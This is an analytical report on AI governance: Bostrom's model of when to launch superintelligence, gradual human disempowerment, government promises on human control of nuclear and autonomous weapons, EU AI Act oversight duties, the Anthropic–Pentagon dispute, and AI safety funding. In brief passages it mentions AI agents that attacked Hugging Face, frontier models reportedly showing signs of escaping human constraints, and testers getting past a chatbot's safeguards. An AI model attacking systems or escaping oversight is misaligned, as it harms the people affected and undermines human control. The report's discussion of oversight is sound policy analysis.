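About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might find ways to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. He argues that waiting until people are sure they can control superintelligence could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

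Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching at once gives a longer average life than never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

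People could also wait while research makes the launch safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more danger from AI than it adds in ordinary deaths. Bostrom's solution implies that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

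where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% or less | none |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

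Waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and it need not last long if progress is very fast. The table also shows that faster safety research would help on Bostrom's own terms. If risk fell by 50 per cent a year instead of 10, the launch could come earlier and with less than a fifth of the danger.

In later models, Bostrom adds that researchers will probably learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. So the best plan is often to build the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it. The length of the pause should depend on safety tests. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret programmes or become a permanent ban.

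The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves out much of what people care about. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Hardly anyone would accept a launch that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and give the other four 1,400 years each, but on that reading it meets the model's test, because the average is 56 years, which is more than 40.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people now alive and sets aside future generations and digital minds. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that many people care about those who come after them, and that few would accept even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in return for a very long life. Häggström also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. The comparison with surgery fails on this point because a surgeon asks the patient, while whoever launches superintelligence imposes the risk on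 everyone without asking them. Bostrom's online introduction to the paper says that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall, and a reply in the same discussion defends the focus on existing people as one component of a wider ethical view. As one component, it is a good reason to take the harms of delay into account, but it cannot justify a launch by itself.

### Reasonable steps, bad total

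People could lose control of their society without any AI disobeying an order. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, which has given employers and governments a reason to keep workers alive, educated and reasonably content. They would lose that reason if AI did the work instead.

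Suppose a company lets an AI run its purchasing because the AI does it better. Competitors have to follow or lose business, and soon companies hand over investment and hiring too. The government now gets most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies instead of from wages, so it has less reason to please voters and more reason to please those companies. If it supports the unemployed with public money, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Each decision made sense for whoever made it, and a company that refused might have gone out of business.

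Making each AI system do what its owner wants would not prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones and taxing AI revenues. They expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the lost economic value creates an incentive to evade them. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

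Jedlička objects that the theory leaves out resistance. In Kulveit's account, the feedback between the economy, culture and the state only makes matters worse, whereas in history people have organised, fought and changed course. Workers who lose their jobs and parents who dislike what AI does to their children are likely to resist. This is a fair criticism of gradual disempowerment as a forecast. It is less reassuring about the danger, because people have to resist while they still have something to withhold, and workers have little leverage in a strike if an AI could already do their jobs.

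### Tests for a handover

Writers on these different subjects suggest similar tests for when a handover is justified. One is whether the system has proved reliable in the conditions where it will be used. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 representative cases in a row without a failure. A city with 10,000 urgent calls a year could collect that many in about four months, but nobody can collect 3,000 representative cases of warnings of nuclear attack.

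*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, shows why simulated attacks are a poor substitute. In 1979 somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into an American nuclear command computer, which set off a false alarm. An AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the attack for a real one, because the tape supplied the same data as a real attack. Only someone who could look beyond the sensors could have recognised the mistake.

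According to the article, AI is less risky in nuclear work when little is at stake, people have time to review its output and there are clear criteria for judging it. People should also be able to isolate the system if it fails and limit the damage. These last two conditions amount to reversibility and a fallback. A city that hands over ambulance dispatch should be able to take it back within minutes, and it needs dispatchers who still practise the job. Wood's anti-tank weapon is reversible only in that it deactivates after an hour, and nobody can undo what it does before then. Succession would be irreversible and leave no fallback.

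Reversibility also depends on the people in charge. Bostrom notes that safety tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to let the results change their plans. A company that has promised its investors a launch date may be unwilling or unable to do that.

Consent should come from the people who bear the risk. Voters or their representatives can agree to an AI dispatcher. For superintelligence, Häggström proposes requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. A majority can still impose a deadly risk on a minority, and on Bostrom's analysis the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. A vote wouldn't remove that conflict, but it would settle it more fairly than leaving the choice to whichever company builds superintelligence first.

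Gradual disempowerment suggests that someone should also apply these tests to handovers as a group. Suppose that every power company in a region gives control of its grid to the same AI, and each plans to borrow electricity from its neighbours if the AI fails. A regulator that examined one company at a time would approve every plan, but a single fault could take down all the grids at once, leaving no neighbour with electricity to lend.

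## What have governments promised about human control?

A regulator can refuse a handover of control to AI only if a rule gives it that power. Governments have made promises about human control of nuclear weapons, civil uses of AI and frontier AI companies, but are still arguing about other weapons. Most of these promises have no legal force, and no inspectors check whether governments keep them. The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, but they don't apply to the armed forces and have not yet taken effect.

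### Nuclear weapons

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision itself.

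The first promise is broader because it requires people to control the actions that inform a decision, including satellite warnings, intelligence analysis and military advice. Under the wording Biden and Xi used, AI could handle all of that unsupervised as long as a person made the final choice.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from seven nuclear-armed states and lists none from Israel or North Korea.

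| State | What the government has said people will control |
|---|---|
| United States | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
| Britain | Its nuclear weapons, through political control "at all times" (June 2022), plus the joint paper |
| France | The joint paper, which France cited again in 2026 |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) |
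| China | The decision to use nuclear weapons (2024); people take "ultimate responsibility" for weapons (2025) |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports human control of decisions on nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

Russia accepts human control in general but opposes putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. That is true, but governments usually settle definitions by negotiating them, and leaving the phrases out lets each government decide for itself whether it has complied.

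In May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases". Its public statements therefore give little support to the claim in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, an opinion piece on military AI (Getto, 2026), that it rolled back the 2024 understanding with China. Congress has also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. That wording doesn't cover the information on which the president bases those decisions.

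None of these statements includes a means of verification. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle. Countries also define the systems it covers differently. Su and colleagues point out that in China "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning and directing forces.

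Promises of human control would be hard to verify even if governments wanted them verified. Countries can count each other's missile launchers by satellite, but they can't see whether an officer questioned a computer's advice or simply passed it on. Inspectors could examine the software, but few governments would show a rival how their warning systems work, and any that did could change the software after the inspectors left.

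According to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), the United States included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions in the first draft of its 2023 declaration on military AI, then dropped it. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies that keep their command systems under human control, but the resolution is not binding.

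In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome calling on governments to act now to prevent the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations (Kimball 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). The appeal puts pressure on governments but is not binding.

### Why a human launch decision is not enough

A president deciding whether to launch relies on other people and machines to know what is happening. Suppose an AI warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a century, and a real attack would come once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years the system would raise about eleven alarms, ten of them false. Even if the screen correctly showed that the sensor data were a 99 per cent match with a missile attack, the chance that an attack was under way would be only about 9 per cent.

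A real attack is much more likely in a crisis, so the president has to interpret the alarm in light of the political situation. Kimball cites a warning from Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, that using AI to merge data from many sources may give leaders false confidence in what they see.

AI can also narrow a president's options. If an algorithm lists the possible responses and omits waiting for more evidence, a president with ten minutes to decide may never consider waiting. AI could also limit the options years earlier, if planners used it to choose the targets in a war plan. In both cases a person would still give the order, so the government could truthfully say it had kept its promise of human control.

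The commander of US nuclear forces told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to his command's mission. He was referring to AI's use in analyzing large amounts of data, not to any authority to launch weapons.

Kimball proposes keeping AI warning systems physically disconnected from launch systems and banning AI from choosing nuclear targets. Disconnecting the systems would prevent a computer from starting a war by itself, but it would not correct false information on the president's screen. Kimball also proposes that governments report regularly on how they use AI in nuclear operations, that independent auditors check their practices, and that nuclear states move away from plans that require prompt retaliation. These measures would do more to address false information. Moving away from prompt retaliation may matter most, because a leader who can safely wait an hour has time to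 question a warning, whether or not it came from AI.

### Autonomous weapons

States have tried to agree on rules for autonomous weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the convention's committees, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft treaty by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A group of seven countries wanted a draft a year sooner.

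The review conference ended on 21 November without authorising negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and raised procedural objections. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

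Delegates instead told a group of government experts to draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts can at least settle definitions and draft rules, but the governments that blocked a treaty mandate this year could also block a binding text in 2028.

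Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as other states did with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They would no longer need American or Russian consent, but the resulting treaty would not bind either country unless it joined. The United States, Russia and China have all stayed out of the mine ban.

For now, the existing laws of war apply. Armies must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. These duties bind commanders whatever weapon they use but don't require a person to approve each attack.

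A treaty on autonomous weapons might also miss systems that only recommend targets, because a system no longer counts as autonomous once an officer has to press a button. A simple rule against autonomous weapons would therefore allow the system that gives an officer three minutes per target.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act is much more specific about what an overseer needs. The company that provides a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. As far as the situation requires, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

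- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- interpret its output correctly and remain alert to automation bias
- decide not to use it, or ignore or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

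An electricity company that used a high-risk AI system to keep its grid safe would have to name its overseers and give them a way to stop the system. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing a decision, and it doesn't require the advance evidence that Ben Green wants. A company could give a trained engineer a stop button but send far too many alerts to review properly. A regulator could object that this oversight was not effective, but would have to prove it.

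Providers of most high-risk systems, including those for power grids, check their own compliance before selling the systems. National authorities can investigate afterwards, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 also does little about agents that a frontier company uses for its own research, such as those that attacked Hugging Face.

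These duties were due to begin in August 2026. A law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as power grids and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts and medical devices. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The case for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider can hardly design for "effective" oversight if nobody has explained how to measure it. But the delay also exempts more systems from the rules. A privately operated system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so a grid company that buys one in 2027 may never have to comply.

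### Frontier companies

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

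The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to have an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

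A company could meet the audit deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no deadline to finish. The dated commitments also don't specify what the controls must achieve. A company might promise to review its agents' logs once a month, and an auditor could confirm that it did, even though a monthly review would be far too slow to stop an attack.

The deadlines are still useful because a named auditor and a published timetable give journalists, investors and legislators a specific promise to ask about. They may also help if the accord becomes law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this when the companies signed it.

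The EU already has binding rules for frontier companies, separate from Article 14. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying voluntary code of practice lists loss of control among those risks. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026.

China has announced plans but no general AI law. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The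 warning suggests that loss of control now worries people close to the leadership, but the announcement does not settle who must be able to stop a system or what happens to a company that cannot.

China has binding rules on generative AI. Since 2023, companies offering services that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Officials use these rules largely to control what the systems tell people. The rules give the state considerable power over companies, but that does not ensure that anyone can control the models.

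### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts to several developers of language models, including Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and refused both restrictions. When Anthropic kept insisting on them, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and, according to Getto, ordered Claude's removal from all military systems.

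In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI models are not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons without human oversight. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up.

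The Pentagon argued that the law, not the company that sells a tool, should set the limits on how armed forces use it. It also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A commander would not want to discover during an operation that a supplier had changed how the software behaved.

Both sides have a good point. It would be strange for Anthropic to decide how a democracy defends itself, since voters can remove a government but not the company's managers. But "any lawful purpose" is a weak limit when no treaty or American statute requires a person to approve each attack. At the UN talks, the United States opposed starting negotiations on a treaty that might have required such approval. Congress could require it by law, and Getto points to a proposal by Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator, for oversight of military AI.

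People usually want a model's developer to be able to correct it, because the developer understands it best. The security argument conflicts with this view, because a military customer sees that power as a way for an outsider to interfere. The Pentagon could reasonably insist on controlling updates to its own copy, but it would then need the expertise to find and correct faults in a model it did not build.

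Courts have ruled both ways, under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation two to one, with the majority accepting the Pentagon's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

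These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier. Even if Anthropic won them completely, the Pentagon would not have to keep a person in control of its weapons, and it could buy a model from a company that asks for no such limit.

### Which promises could be enforced today

As of early December 2026, nobody could take a nuclear-armed state to court for letting AI shape a launch decision, and the state could change its policy on this without telling anyone. The UN talks had produced no new rule on autonomous weapons. Prosecutors can charge commanders with war crimes under existing law, but they generally have to prove intent or recklessness, which is difficult if the commander believed a machine's mistaken report.

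The White House cannot fine a company for missing a deadline in a voluntary accord. Such promises may still be enforceable indirectly, because American law forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could face legal action, but one that openly abandoned its promise probably would not.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the clearest exception. The Commission can already demand information from a frontier company and fine it for failing to assess or reduce a serious risk. The Commission would still have to show that the company's measures were inadequate, which is difficult without agreed ways to measure the risk.

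Article 14 will add a more direct duty in December 2027. From then on, a company could face a large fine for selling a new AI system to run a power grid if staff had no workable way to stop it. An army could still have one officer approve 200 targets a day without facing such a penalty, unless its conduct broke the existing laws of war.

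## Who pays for AI safety research now, and why might it be too little?

Regulators can do little about a dangerous AI system until researchers work out how to measure the danger. Foundations, governments and companies all pay for some of this research. Six large funders are on course to give about $1.75 billion for AI safety in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Published government budgets are smaller, and the frontier companies don't publish what they spend. Economic theory suggests that the total will be too little, because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the research.

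### Why each payer waits for the others

Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $300 million of harm to each of ten states. A state that paid for it alone would lose $700 million, so none would. Yet the programme would save the ten states $3 billion in total, a net gain of $2 billion. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $100 million and come out $200 million ahead.

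A state that let the other nine pay, which economists call free-riding, would do better still. It would keep the full $300 million, while the others would each come out about $189 million ahead. Every state can see this, so each may decline to pay, and the research may never happen even though all ten want it.

Sometimes a smaller group will pay anyway. Four of the ten states could pay $250 million each and still come out $50 million ahead, even if the other six gave nothing. A single state with $1.2 billion at stake could pay for everything and still profit. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) think great powers might play this role in AI safety, but warn that powers acting alone may also speed up the race between them.

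Companies have a similar problem. Suppose a company spends $50 million developing a way to detect when a model is hiding something. The method saves the company and each of its four rivals $30 million in failures. Together they save $150 million, but the company that paid for the research is $20 million worse off. It would probably rather spend the money on making its model more capable, since customers pay for that.

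Legal liability can give companies a reason to prevent harm, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk each year of causing a disaster that would cost $500 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the owners can lose only their $10 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million a year. Research that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 billion a year to the world and $50 million a year to the owners. Unless the law also requires something in advance, such as insurance, the owners have no financial reason to spend more than $50 million a year on that research.

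The largest frontier companies have much more to lose. Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), so the threat of damages could deter it from causing large disasters. American regulators use a figure of roughly $10 million a death when they weigh the cost of safety rules, and at that rate the damages would exceed $900 billion after 90,000 deaths. A small developer with few assets would reach the limit of what it could pay sooner, but it can still release an open-weight model that anyone could misuse.

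### Which safety research is a public good

A published method for testing AI models is a public good. If a company patents its method or keeps it secret, the method becomes what Blomquist and colleagues call a "club good", like a satellite network that many people could use at once but only subscribers can. Chips and researchers are private goods, because those working on one project are not available for another. If a fault exists in only one company's model, the repair is useful to hardly anyone else, so that company should pay for it and normally will.

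A company can keep a safety method secret so that its rivals can't use it, but if a rival's AI then causes a disaster, the company may suffer along with everyone else.

Governments have their own reasons to keep safety research secret, because some of it also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think tests, monitoring tools, shutdown mechanisms and incident response plans can mostly be separated from capability research. Alignment and reliability research are harder to separate, and a state may refuse to share them with a rival. One suggestion is to share such findings through trusted intermediaries, or to release the main principles without the sensitive details.

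Calling safety a public good also carries a risk. Companies may invest less in safety research if they expect to have to share the results. A grant that requires the results to be public avoids this problem, because the researchers don't have to earn the money back from sales.

### Finding a method and getting everyone to use it

In the standard theory of public goods, the total supply is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other cases. With a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it, everyone can use it. The supply of a *weakest-link* good depends only on the smallest contribution, as with a sea wall around an island, where the water comes in at the lowest stretch.

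Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall further short for best-shot goods than in the standard case, and less far short for weakest-link goods. A laboratory that expects another to find the vaccine has little reason to look for it. On the island, nobody can leave the wall to the neighbours, because anyone who neglects their own stretch gets flooded too.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found strong support for these predictions. It also points out that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. The ten states might therefore do better than the arithmetic suggests, though governments under pressure from voters and rivals may not behave like people in an experiment.

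Producing safety knowledge is often close to a best-shot problem. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. Once one team has published a method that works on large models, a second team that finds the same method adds little. The theory predicts the worst shortage for this kind of problem, and it favours spending heavily on a few strong attempts. Funders shouldn't put all the money into one attempt, because nobody knows in advance which will succeed. Three independent attempts with a 20 per cent chance each have a 49 per cent chance of at least one success.

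Applying the knowledge is closer to a weakest-link problem, since a published method doesn't reduce the risk at a company that ignores it. Suppose four careful companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a fifth, careless company has a 20 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 26 per cent. Halving the risk at all four careful companies lowers that chance only to about 23 per cent, while halving it at the careless one lowers it to about 17 per cent.

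This isn't a pure weakest-link case, because the careful companies' efforts still help. Islanders also maintain their wall partly because they all fear the sea, whereas a company that doubts the danger of AI, or can't afford the precautions, may do nothing however much the others do. More research grants won't fix that. The other companies might gain by sharing their safety tools and expertise with it for free, and governments can require it to meet a standard.

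### What governments pay

Britain has one of the best-funded public bodies in AI safety research. The New York Times reported that by May 2026 the government had backed its AI Security Institute, which has roughly 100 staff, with £360 million (about $480 million). In October the government announced another £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

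The new money was part of a package of about £600 million that the press widely described as AI security funding. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists what it will pay for:

| Purpose | £ million |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 |
| Biosecurity, including a new laboratory | 165 |
| Cyber defence | 130 |
| Investment in robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing | 60 |
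| AI research and procurement contracts | 60 |
| Regional AI projects | 30 |
| Research on AI's economic impact | 23 |
| Chip design academy | 18 |
| Prize for AI solutions to policy problems | 15 |

Only the institute's share, about a fifth of the total, is clearly safety research. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect new diseases and speed up work on vaccines. That could save many lives if somebody misuses AI to make a pathogen, but it won't make an AI system easier to correct or stop. Most of the cyber money is for general security, and the robotics fund is industrial policy. It is also unclear how many years the institute's £120 million will cover, so the figure isn't necessarily a yearly budget.

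Much of the institute's work is testing. Its staff recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute reports such weaknesses to the companies so they can fix them. But it shares a lot of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so British taxpayers are partly paying for a club good. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a public list of weaknesses would help attackers.

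Even with more money, the institute may find it hard to hire more staff. It pays at most £145,000 a year below senior level, and many of its researchers turned down packages worth millions at AI companies.

The institute also funds outsiders through its Challenge Fund, which offers researchers anywhere in the world up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. A larger programme, the Alignment Project, pools money from several countries and companies, much as the ten states would have to do. It had raised more than £27 million by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

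Canada's contribution shows one way to make sharing the cost of safety research more attractive, which is to fund researchers at home even though the findings may help everyone. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes $1 million, presumably Canadian, for four projects in Canada.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will receive only about $10 million in 2026. Australia, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also set up AI safety institutes. Comparable budget figures for the Japanese and Chinese bodies, and for safety research by the EU's AI Office, are hard to find, so any sum of the known figures understates what governments spend.

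Government funding for AI safety research overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's history. Foundation funding has grown so quickly since then that it may well be ahead again.

### What foundations pay

*AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for people seeking or giving grants, has the most complete recent list. These are its figures for six of the main funders:

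| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | The funder's forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Twice the total for the first half-year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from partial announcements |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Middle of a planned range |
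| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate |

The totals are $535 million for 2025 and $1.75 billion for 2026. Both are probably a little high, because some money passes through two organisations and is counted twice. Adding the funding that recipients announce would cause more double counting. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) is about a research group whose backers include three of the funders in the table or their partners, so the totals already include some of its money.

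Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a lower figure for 2025, $351 million, up from $168 million in 2024. The two counts may be based on different definitions of AI safety. The foundation expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

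Committed money may take years to spend. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, will receive $68 million over three. Coefficient's total also includes money for security and for recruiting and training people for the field, so the amount that pays for research in 2026 is well below $1 billion.

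AI safety research is short of people as well as money. Coefficient Giving reports that its main constraint is its own staff's time, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Such a concentrated bet makes sense for a best-shot good.

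The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI and plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Much of that has nothing to do with safety research. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 local nonprofits. Mahajan and Trefethen justify the health grants by arguing that no single institution may have enough incentive to create some very valuable datasets, which is also the argument for funding safety research. The foundation's money for "AI resilience" covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people as well as model safety, so the $250 million in the table is too high for safety research alone.

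Foundations may soon have far more to give. Coefficient Giving's chief executive projected that wealth from AI could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since gone public. It has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity (KQED, *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*). These gifts will go to many causes, and nobody knows how much will reach safety research.

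Safety funding also depends on the success of the companies whose products the researchers study. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if frontier companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that some funders outside those companies have also invested heavily in AI. One commenter thought this might not matter, since safety money would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is only partly reassuring, because the models already in use would still need monitoring.

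Funders that own part of an AI company may have a conflict of interest too, because bad news about the company's models makes them poorer. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. A foundation could also sell its shares and invest elsewhere.

### What companies pay

Several of the largest contributions that companies announced in 2026 were computing power or software instead of cash. Nvidia promised British academic laboratories $250 million worth of computing over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents, as The News International reported in *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic together offered the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million worth of computing, model access, usage credits and technical support (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI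 biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

Credits can be very useful, because safety experiments need a lot of computing. But they can't pay salaries, and credits for one company's models can't buy tests of another's. They may also cost the giver much less than their stated value. If a company charges £100 for a service that costs it £40 to provide, £100 million of credits costs it £40 million if they are all used, and less if they aren't. So a pound of credits shouldn't count the same as a pound in cash.

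Some large sums go to security in general. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations that run critical services in the United States defend themselves against cyberattacks. It will provide AI tools, training and technical help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This may make hospitals and power companies safer, but it doesn't fund research on keeping OpenAI's agents under control.

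The largest unknown is what frontier companies spend on their own safety research. They employ many of the field's best-known researchers and have computing power that few universities can match. An outsider can estimate the spending from the number of staff, but the estimate depends on what counts as safety research. Suppose a company has 200 people on its safety teams and each costs $1 million a year, for a total of $200 million. If each also uses $2 million of computing, the total is $600 million. If the company also counts 400 people who work on making the model follow instructions reliably, at the same $3 million each, it can report $1.8 billion.

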